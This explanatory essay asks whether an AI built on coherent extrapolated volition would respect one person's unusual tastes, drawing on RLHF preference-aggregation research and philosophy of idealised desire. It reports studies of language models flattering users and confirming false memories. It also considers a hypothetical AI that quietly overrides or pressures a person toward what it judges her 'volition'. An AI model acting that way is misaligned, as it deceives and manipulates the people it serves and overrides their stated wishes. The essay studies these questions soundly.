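# Would an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition respect unusual individual preferences?

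## What coherent extrapolated volition proposes, and what respecting a preference could mean

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on those wishes wherever they agree. He wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was work in progress, and he warned that he might scrap the idea within a year.

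Under CEV, the programmers specify a method for finding out what people would want, and the AI carries it out. The programmers could instead write down their own values and have the AI pursue those, but Yudkowsky thought this would fail even if the programming worked. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that an AI built on ten principles would disregard all the rest. It might restrict people's liberty to keep them from harm. A list also locks in the moral opinions of whoever writes it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital, illustrates this with the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

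Under coherent extrapolated volition, a person with unusual tastes benefits because programmers don't judge those tastes. But they haven't promised her anything either, and the AI acts on what people's wishes have in common.

### Decision and volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in either box A or box B. He wrongly guesses A and asks for that box. His decision is box A, but he wants box B in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition", because he would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was and will be disappointed when he opens A. Giving him box A because he asked for it does not help him. Arbital gives a more everyday example, in which a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you suppose she would want it if she could see what you see.

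Extrapolation means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, more thought and more self-understanding. Sometimes this takes only a small correction, but harder questions require more. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred's volition is on how to write one. Fred would first need years of education. He would also have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and his answers might depend on how those years went. Even so, today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. He would not want an AI that covers the solar system in paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

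The AI would start from a readout of Fred's brain or a model of his mind and apply some procedure to it. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic" and acknowledges that the label guarantees nothing, because a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves could also be called a dynamic.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The 2004 definition names four conditions under which the AI should ask what people would wish.

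- "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, like Fred's about the boxes.
- "Thought faster" adds what a person would see after further reflection. Somebody planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, given another week, prefer a simple one. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" discounts desires that a person would rather not have. Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
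- "Had grown up farther together" brings in the effects that people have on one another. The AI extrapolates people in company, since nobody becomes who they are in a padded cell.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and keeps options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. People's wishes also govern how the extrapolation is done, so a desire is included in a person's volition only if that person would want it included.

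Suppose a woman named Mira wants warm baths, familiar songs and light comedies for as long as she lives, and doesn't want anyone to change her into someone who prefers harder pleasures. Her tastes are ordinary, but few people share her wish for nothing more demanding, ever, in a future where an AI could make much else possible. She has one preference about how she spends her days and another about what she will continue to want. An AI could satisfy the first while violating the second, for example by running her baths for years while gently persuading her to prefer opera.

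Mira is like Fred at the boxes if she avoids difficult music only because she wrongly believes she could never follow it. She has then made a mistake of fact, and her volition may differ from her decision. If she knows what she is missing and still prefers the songs, the AI has no mistake to correct under the "knew more" condition.

Yudkowsky offers some measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far an extrapolated wish can guide action. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. If Mira would keep to her comedies in half of the plausible ways her life could go on and drop them in the other half, her wish has a wide spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if she got one but would complain indignantly if she did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance, Mira would readily agree once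 it was explained. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous. If spread and muddle grow too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

Mira's current wishes are steady and do not contradict each other. Distance is more likely to cause trouble for her, because the further the AI extrapolates, the less the person whose wishes it consults might resemble her.

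Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions are neither muddled nor widely spread and no strong disagreement counters it. It comes in degrees and depends on both how many people agree and how strongly they feel. Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to block coherence than to create it.

All of this belongs to what Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic, the procedure that the programmers start the AI with. The AI might use it early on to ask what procedure people would prefer, and could then replace it with that procedure or with something that is not an AI at all. The paper also sketches what a pleasant world under CEV might be like, with simple rules that people can understand and learn. But Yudkowsky keeps such features out of the initial dynamic because they are guesses and are harder to take out later than to put in. This matters to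 someone in Mira's position because CEV, as he wrote it, mostly offers predictions that extrapolated humanity would choose to protect her, rather than protections that the programmers write into the starting procedure.

### A proposal that nobody has built

No such AI exists, and Yudkowsky does not think anyone should attempt one soon. In Arbital's account, CEV is meant only for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. A project might adopt CEV as the goal of its second AI, after building a first one that carries out limited tasks. Even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden when someone tries to specify it, so in this account CEV would run on top of a system that has already learned to do what people mean, which would in turn run on top of a system for learning goals. In the version of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*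 last updated in May 2025, Yudkowsky calls CEV "far out of reach for our first try" because he thinks what the programmers would have to teach is too weird and complicated to get right the first time.

*Aligned to whom?*, an undated page in the online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the question of whose values to put into an AI "moot" because nobody can yet put any particular goal into one. The page still gives CEV as the pair's answer if that ever changes, but says the AI would not need to solve every problem in human life, only enough of them to make a catastrophe unlikely.

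Other writers on alignment have since pursued different goals. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent end point. *Position* (2026) argues for a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, regardless of what idealised people would want, and objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem".

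No experiment can settle what a CEV-based AI would do with Mira. An answer has to rest on the specification, Yudkowsky's reasons for it, and the objections others have raised. Yudkowsky was wary of arguments about what CEV would produce, which he thought were great fun but a waste of time. In 2004 he announced that people who wanted to have them on the SL4 mailing list would have to pay the Singularity Institute $10 for 48 hours or $1000 for a pass until the Singularity, though anyone could point out a problem with the proposal for free.

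### Kinds of preference

How an AI ought to treat an unusual preference depends a good deal on what the preference is about. Mira's preferences are only about her own life, and they take few resources to satisfy, since she needs hot water, some recordings and a screen. A man who wants a mountain range to himself also has a preference about his own life, but satisfying it would prevent everyone else from using the mountains.

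Someone who wants the night sky to be as dark as it was before satellites has a preference about the shared world. She cannot have a dark sky unless everyone else has one too, including people who want the satellites.

Mira's neighbour thinks a life of light comedies is a waste and wants her to grow out of it. This is a preference about another person, and if the AI gives it the same standing as Mira's own, her neighbours will partly decide how she spends her evenings.

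An unsigned comment below Arbital's account draws part of this distinction. The commenter grants that a superintelligence might make the world so rich that people need not fight over shares, so far as they "just want to live happy, normal lives". But many people also have preferences about what happens in the world, and the commenter argues that these almost inevitably compete because realising any of them takes resources. This argument favours Mira, whose preference takes almost no resources. It does not resolve her conflict with her neighbour, whose wish may also take few resources, because no amount of wealth will satisfy both of them.

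These distinctions are not always clear. If Mira wants her old friends to keep watching the comedies with her, her preference is about other people, who may have wishes of their own.

### Counted, left alone, helped

"Respect" is also ambiguous. In the weakest sense, the AI respects Mira's preference if it counts the preference when working out what humanity would want. *Aligned to whom?* recommends extrapolating all living humans, and Arbital's account includes young children and uncontacted tribes. It is less certain how much detail about each person would be included. Yudkowsky describes extrapolating individual minds, but the AI is trying to approximate the volition of a population, and he allows that most fine details about individuals may only add to the spread, or may not cohere with other people's wishes enough to matter. He writes that he would enjoy the sense of participation that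 came from knowing his own choices had played a part, but he guesses that CEV could work without it. A taste like Mira's could therefore drop out, and even if the AI counts it, other preferences could outweigh it.

Being left alone, which means that nobody, including the AI, interferes with her preference, is worth more to Mira. In Arbital's example, people's extrapolated wishes agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but differ on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not meddle with the second. Yudkowsky likewise hoped in 2004 that humanity's extrapolated volition would choose a "small set of universal background rules" and not manage the details of each life. How Mira spends her evenings seems much like a choice of toppings, but the AI leaves toppings alone because people's wishes about them diverge. If most extrapolated people came to agree that nobody should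 spend a whole life on light comedies, that disagreement would no longer protect Mira, and whether she was left alone would depend on how much weight her own objection carried.

She might also want the AI to help satisfy her preference. If everyone else loses interest in the old songs, non-interference will not keep the recordings playable. Yudkowsky lists helping people among his motives for CEV, and Arbital extends the idea to groups with the example of fetching juice for two people when you can carry only one kind. You should bring one that both like or, if there is none, flip a coin to decide who gets a favourite and choose one that the other can tolerate. But help is risky for Mira, because under CEV the AI helps a person's volition. Yudkowsky's ways of helping Fred include advising him to ask for box B, handing him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. An AI that had concluded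 that Mira would want harder pleasures could tell her about them or press them on her, and call either one help. In that case she would do better with an AI that left her alone.

Whichever kind of respect she hopes for, her preference must pass through several steps. The AI must first learn what she wants, though few people resemble her. It must then extrapolate her wishes, and her taste for simple pleasures may not survive. Next it must combine her extrapolated wishes with those of billions of people who do not share them, using Yudkowsky's test of coherence or another rule, such as bargaining or voting. If the result goes against her, her only protection is what the design provides: rights that the programmers built in from the start, control over preferences about her own life, or a domain or share of resources of her own.

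## Learning what one unusual person wants

Yudkowsky meant CEV to start from "a detailed model of each individual mind". The model has to be good enough to estimate what would happen if you gained new knowledge or sat and thought for a year, and how your opinions would develop over fifty years.

He also allowed that details as fine as Mira's taste might be left out. This could happen before the AI extrapolates anything. The AI might learn that she loves light comedies and set this aside as too rare to affect the result. It might also judge in advance that such details will not matter and never look closely at hers. That would be worse, because nobody could check afterwards what it had missed.

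No AI today can model a mind as coherent extrapolated volition would require. But developers already train AI systems on the preferences of large numbers of people, and researchers have measured what happens to rare preferences in that training.

### One score for everybody

The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect these choices from many people and use them to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying far from how it wrote before.

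To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer x a score r(x) and assumes that

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a larger gap makes the better answer win more often.

Suppose 100 people, Mira among them, want a film for the evening. Answer C recommends a complex drama and answer S a simple comedy. Ninety people always pick C and ten always pick S. To match the 90% win rate for C, a single reward model fitted to all their choices has to score C higher than S by ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. These scores describe somebody who wavers between the two films and picks the drama nine times in ten, which none of the hundred people does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

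The penalty then decides how often anyone sees the comedy. If developers maximise the expected score minus λ times the distance from the starting model (its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

where p₀(y) is the probability the starting model gave it. Let the starting model recommend each film half the time. With λ = 1, the odds for the drama are 9 to 1 and the comedy appears 10% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds are 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion to 1, and the comedy appears about 3 times in 10 billion. Nobody's taste has changed between the two cases. Even the milder setting serves Mira badly, since it recommends her a comedy one evening in ten and recommends one just as often to the ninety people who don't want it.

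Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Distributional Preference Learning* that learning from pooled comparisons works like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. Developers who think they are measuring the quality of answers are in effect counting votes, and the comedy loses because it gets only 10% of them.

This kind of election also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, each of the ninety values the drama at 0.55 and the comedy at 0.5, while each of the ten values the drama at 0 and the comedy at 1. Showing everyone the comedy would be better, with an average of 0.55 against 0.495 for the drama, but the comparisons show only that ninety people picked the drama.

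Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by what they call distortion, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a method delivers. In their model people choose with some randomness, and a number β sets how closely choices follow satisfaction. At β = 5, somebody who gets 0.55 from one film and 0.5 from the other picks the favourite about 56% of the time, while somebody who gets 1 from one and nothing from the other picks it more than 99% of the time. Choices therefore carry some information about strength of feeling. Even so, when each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

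(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β for large β, and the distortion can grow exponentially once developers limit how far the model may move from its starting point.

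These are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't measure how badly any actual chatbot does. They also concern the average user, so a system could have no distortion and still recommend Mira a drama every night if the other ninety cared enough about their dramas.

### When a taste looks like a mistake

The pooled model assumes that everybody shares one underlying ranking and that disagreement is noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common fix that gives each person a "rationality" parameter, which is higher the more closely their choices follow the shared ranking. This makes things worse for Mira, who picks the comedy every time. If the parameter cannot go below zero, her best-fitting value is zero, the same as for a person who answers at random.

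CEV is supposed to correct people's mistakes. An AI that had learned about people in this way might mistake Mira's steady preference for an error and remove it on the grounds that she wouldn't have it if she "knew more".

Cleaning the data can have a similar effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at people who rated the harmfulness of texts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Mira gives the same answer every time, so she should pass a filter for self-contradiction, which Yudkowsky would call muddle, but a filter for disagreement with other people would remove her.

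Even a method meant to help minorities can give less weight to the preferences that most set them apart. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts a general reward model to a minority. The method discards the choices on which the minority and the general model agree, which makes sense because those choices don't show how the minority differs. But among the remaining choices, it gives less weight to those that diverge most, because they might make the result too biased. That is a reasonable precaution against careless raters, but it also reduces the influence of sincere choices.

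### Sameness in what models write

A system can't easily satisfy a rare preference if it hardly ever produces what the person wants. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model they tested to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind real users make. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. Across 25 models, answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, most of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river.

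Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think this overstates the problem. They point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 mark. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But nobody has yet compared the models with people answering the same requests, and people may choose rivers too.

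When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river, but the others included glaciers, candles and a pickpocket. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. This is fairly good news for someone with unusual tastes, because the models can still produce rare answers if she asks for them.

Whether a shared model can serve an unusual person depends on how rarely it produces the answers she wants. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to serve an individual, and one of the least resource-intensive is to have a shared model write many answers and select the one that suits her. If Mira wants a comedy and the model recommends one 10% of the time, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of including at least one. If it recommends one 3 times in 10 billion, she would need more than 2 billion attempts for an even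 chance. She could ask for a comedy outright, but an AI that acts on its own estimate of what she wants might not wait for her to ask.

### A model for each person

Mira's preference for comedy doesn't really conflict with the ninety drama lovers' preference. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user who want different answers. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average satisfaction of one half, while a policy that takes each user's type into account gives everyone what they want. A system that could tell the hundred film-goers apart would likewise satisfy all of them. This works best for preferences about one's own life, since Mira can watch a comedy without stopping anyone else from watching a drama.

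*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for abandoning the pooled approach. It points out that a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a system that is wrong for her in all three respects. But her preferences are also hard to learn, because the system has few similar users to learn from. If one person in ten shares each of her three tastes, and the tastes are independent, only one in a thousand shares all three.

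One person doesn't make enough choices to train a separate reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that developers therefore assume people's tastes vary in only a few ways, and estimate where each person falls. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats each person's scores as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions, with no negative weights. Suppose one function rewards emotional depth, the other rewards originality, and both score a certain drama above a certain comedy. Every mix of the two will then score the drama higher, so the model can't represent the preference of someone who likes the comedy more, however many choices that person makes.

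Mira needs a scoring function that favours comedies, and the system derives its functions from differences between people. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) works out mathematically when this succeeds, and one condition is that the population includes users whose preferences reveal the relevant differences. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) find the differences with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which data vary most. Their system adapted quickly to new users in control tasks, including users unlike those in its original data. But a taste that Mira shares with hardly anybody adds very little to the total variation, so such a technique is likely to drop it.

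Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *PAFO* how much this matters in practice. They measured how often reward models correctly predicted which of two answers a user preferred, using two preference datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. Guessing would be right half the time. GPO, VPL and P-RLHF are existing methods that adapt to each user.

| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
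|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight for minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

An accuracy of 31% or 34% is worse than guessing, so the opposite of these models' predictions would usually have been right. The models had apparently learned the majority's taste and attributed it to everyone, rather than simply failing to learn what the minority wanted. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which adds up errors over the whole data set, so that common preferences supply most of the signal even when the model has room for rare ones.

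Giving minorities more weight fixes much of this, but it lowers the majority's score on DSP by about 2 percentage points. PAFO avoids nearly all of that loss. It trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one model to imitate whichever specialist fits the user. But the developers must know during training who belongs to which group, and each group must be large enough to train a specialist, so Mira benefits only if there are enough people like her.

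Another approach is to ask Mira what she wants. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several systems that ask their users, including one that learns what a user wants through open-ended conversation and one that builds a personal reward model from the user's own criticisms. Other people can't easily check the results, so Mira should be the one to judge whether an answer suits her. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models that judged personalised answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and even the trained human raters agreed only moderately with each other.

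### Groups, and the worst-off group

A model that adapts to groups is a middle option between one model for everybody and one for each person. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns from one comparison per user and serves many overlapping groups at once. They tested it on the ratings that 3,369 people gave four coffees, using six groups, including parents, people who work from home, and the whole population. They simulated a single comparison from each person's ratings, trained the system on these comparisons, and measured each group's distortion on people the system had not seen.

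For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 with a random choice of coffee, and 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population. Learning from everyone's preferences therefore left the worst-served group worse off than choosing at random.

Random choice did much worse in a second test, in which a language model played sixteen different characters and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice, which did badly partly because two of the explanations were wrong. Pooled learning is useful for avoiding things that hardly anybody wants, but less useful for matters of taste, such as choosing between coffees.

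The method's guarantee weakens as groups get smaller. The bound on a group's error shrinks with the square root of the expected number of its members in the data. If Mira were a group of her own and the system learned from one comparison per person, that number would be at most one. The bound would then exceed the largest possible error, so she would have no guarantee. She could be counted in a bigger group, such as people over sixty, but the guarantee covers the group's average, and she might be just as unusual within that group.

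Developers can also train a system to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. MaxMin-RLHF does this, following the maximin principle that a society should favour its worst-off members. In the film example, if everybody gets full satisfaction from their favourite and none from the other film, a single policy under this rule would recommend each film half the time. Mira would get her comedy more often than before, but the ninety would get their drama less often, even though each person could have watched their own film. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a related objection, that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

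### Knowing a person and flattering her

A system that knows a lot about Mira might use that knowledge to please her, which researchers call sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define it as agreement when the situation calls for correction or resistance. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited such agreement and sent them to 14 language models. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Including a conversation with a different user also raised it, so the models were partly reacting to personal information in general.

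A common explanation is that people reward flattery when they choose between answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for this in three large collections of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the difference was often largest where the user was right. These measurements rely on a language-model grader, which matched the majority of human graders on 275 of 299 examples.

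It is less clear whether the flattery affects the models' judgments. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on moral dilemmas from people's lives, and seven used significantly more validating language when they had personal information. But the information did not systematically change whom they judged to be at fault, so the added validation did not necessarily make them less honest.

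An assistant that tells Mira there is nothing wrong with liking light comedies isn't flattering her, because she really does like them. But if she wrongly says she could never follow difficult music, agreeing with her is flattery. The AI would also record her mistake as part of what she wants, when CEV would need to identify it as a mistake.

Flattery can also add false information to the record. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that remember their users, includes a category for assistants that confirm false memories. If Mira's neighbour told her assistant that she had always secretly wanted to like opera, such an assistant might agree.

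### Reading minds instead of choices

An AI with a readout of Mira's brain would know far more about her than which film she picked. It could see how strongly she feels, so the limits that Gölz and colleagues proved, which come from trying to infer satisfaction from comparisons, would not apply. It also would not have to describe her as a mix of other people's tastes. Much of what goes wrong in present systems comes from having too little information about each person, and those failures are not evidence about an AI that has enough information.

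The problem in the film example would remain even if developers knew everyone's preferences perfectly. They could be certain that ten people love comedies, and a single policy that maximises the average would still recommend the drama to everyone if the other ninety cared about it enough. Knowing those preferences would not settle whether the AI should look for one answer or many.

Whether an AI running CEV would have such knowledge is also uncertain. Somebody asked Yudkowsky what would happen if the AI could predict a person only with a simulation so detailed that it was itself a person. He replied that ruling out such simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, but that the AI might still predict humanity as a whole. It might be 99% confident, for example, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. He thought this could be enough for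 emergency first aid and for writing the procedure that replaces the initial dynamic, though he worried that the restriction might introduce systematic biases.

An estimate like this resembles an opinion poll. The AI can learn from it that about a fifth of people disagree, but not whether Mira is one of them. If the AI then used patterns in the population to fill in what it did not know about her, it would be in much the same position as the reward models that Zhao and colleagues tested, whose errors systematically made unusual people look like everyone else. A far more capable AI might notice such errors and correct for them, but the 2004 proposal does not require it to.

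A poll may be all the AI needs to decide a question like whether to prevent a catastrophe. For Mira's evenings, a lot depends on what the AI does next. If the procedure that replaces the initial dynamic has the AI ask each person how she wants to live, leaving Mira's tastes out of the first estimate does her no harm. If the AI instead treats that estimate as a description of everybody, it will give her a lot of dramas, because the estimate left out her tastes.

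## Extrapolating a person: which preferences survive

Even if the AI has learned exactly what Mira wants, including that nobody change her, her taste could disappear when the AI extrapolates her wishes, before it consults anybody else.

Arbital lists three directions in which the AI extrapolates a person: she learns more facts, considers more arguments, and gains self-knowledge and some self-control. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes his motive is kindness, might change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions and noticed how bitter he was towards people who wear green shoes.

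### Mistakes, unwanted desires and brute tastes

Some preferences depend on a false belief. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Extrapolation removes this preference, and Alfred has little to complain about, since the puppy could never have been happy.

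Extrapolation can also add preferences. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Sobel thinks eating it could benefit him even though he doesn't want it now.

Extrapolation removes other preferences because the person would rather not have them, like Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but Yudkowsky supposes we can see in Fred's mind that this is a rationalisation of his hatred. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually realise that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger, and with less hatred he would be horrified that he had wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky considers it a medium-distance extrapolation to leave the killing out of Fred's volition, though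 he suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would think it as short a step as telling Fred which box holds the diamond.

Fred's case is fairly easy because his moral beliefs, his hopes and his predicted regrets all count against the killing. In other people these may conflict, and Arbital concedes that it is unclear which parts of a person should control which others. Suppose Mira were embarrassed by her comedies because her family used to laugh at them. The AI could treat her taste for them like Fred's hatred and remove it. But Carlsmith also imagines Betty, who feels passionately about a cause and would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in. If the AI treated Mira's embarrassment like Betty's passion, it would remove the embarrassment and leave her taste alone. Mira isn't actually embarrassed, and wants to remain as she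 is. The condition "were more the people we wished we were" therefore protects her taste, provided that her wish to stay the same also survives extrapolation.

No fact contradicts a brute taste, such as a liking for butter pecan ice cream. Sobel describes a careful way to test which flavour somebody likes best. The testers could cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the same flavour doesn't always follow toothpaste. These steps give her a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like, but they don't establish which one she should like. Similarly, the AI can correct Mira's belief that she could never follow difficult music and show her what following it is like. If she still prefers her songs, she isn't making a mistake. But new experiences might cause her to stop preferring them, and the AI then has to decide whether she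 has learned something or merely changed.

### The ideal self and the ideal adviser

Philosophers discussed similar questions long before 2004. Full-information theories hold that what is good for a person is roughly what she would want if she fully understood her situation and the ways her life could go. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must be linked to what motivates her and that her motivations are a better guide when she is well informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, argue that an AI may have to extrapolate individuals before it can extrapolate humanity, so any problems with these theories could also be problems for CEV.

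One problem is that a fully informed person has different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton (1986) avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual person to want in her actual situation. Connie Rosati calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" theories in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995).

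This choice matters for Mira. Her fully informed self might know every comedy ever made, see each joke coming, and not want to watch any more of them. If the AI gave the actual Mira whatever this self wants for itself, it would take her comedies away. If the AI instead asked this self for advice, it might say that the actual Mira should keep watching because she still laughs at them.

But she could also do worse with an adviser. Suppose her informed self still loves the songs and wants nothing else for itself. An AI that copied this wish would play the songs. Railton, though, asks what the actual Mira should want, and her informed self might think that somebody with forty years left would benefit from coming to like something else as well. It would then recommend the kind of change that Mira has asked everyone not to make.

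The 2004 definition leaves both readings open. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky later described something close to an adviser. He would give the extrapolated volition an accurate model of the original person, so that it predicts her real reactions instead of assuming she would react as it does.

### Whether anyone can compare every life

To advise Mira well, her informed self has to know what a life of opera and a life of familiar songs are each like for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. As Muehlhauser and Williamson explain, he claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In Sobel's example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a different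 first kiss would have been like. Likewise, once Mira has trained her ear on difficult music, she can't hear her familiar songs the way she would have without that training.

Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He doubts that this would work, because suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. A person's informed selves at different times may also give conflicting advice, with no clear way to choose between them.

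Rosati questions whether a neutral adviser is possible. According to Norlin's 1995 review of her paper, choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means cultivating some sensibilities and suppressing others. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that the actual person may not care what her adviser wants. For example, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

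Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that these arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know, rather than everything the person is capable of knowing. Sobel himself still thought in 2009 that informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being available. He thinks the purpose of idealising someone is to give her an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. He notes that other philosophers asked for less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately.

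Muehlhauser and Williamson give another reason to think CEV can survive the objection. Philosophers use full information to define what is good for someone, so their theories have to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas an AI only needs a reasonably accurate estimate. In *Against utilitarianism*, a commentary on Sobel, the blogger Gwern similarly traces Sobel's conclusion to the premise that the adviser must never err. This reply works well for questions like whether someone would want to avoid drinking bleach. It is less reassuring for Mira, since an adviser who is only roughly right could easily misjudge which of two pleasant lives suits her better.

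Yudkowsky doubts that living a life always makes you a better judge of it. A version of himself who was addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, and he doesn't want the AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He suggests that the AI should use his current values to judge a future experience, including how he now feels about acquiring new desires and having them fulfilled. By that standard, Mira's present wish to stay as she is would count in favour of the songs, and a future Mira's enthusiasm for opera would not by itself count against them. People who accept Mill's test, which trusts the judgement of those who know both pleasures, will reply that opera is not comparable to heroin.

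### One person's parliament

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest dropping the single adviser. They adapt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates vote and trade with each other. The AI would simulate many versions of one person, starting at different times and developing in different ways, and appoint some of them as delegates. Nobody has to live every life or forget anything, and delegates who disagree have a way to reach a decision.

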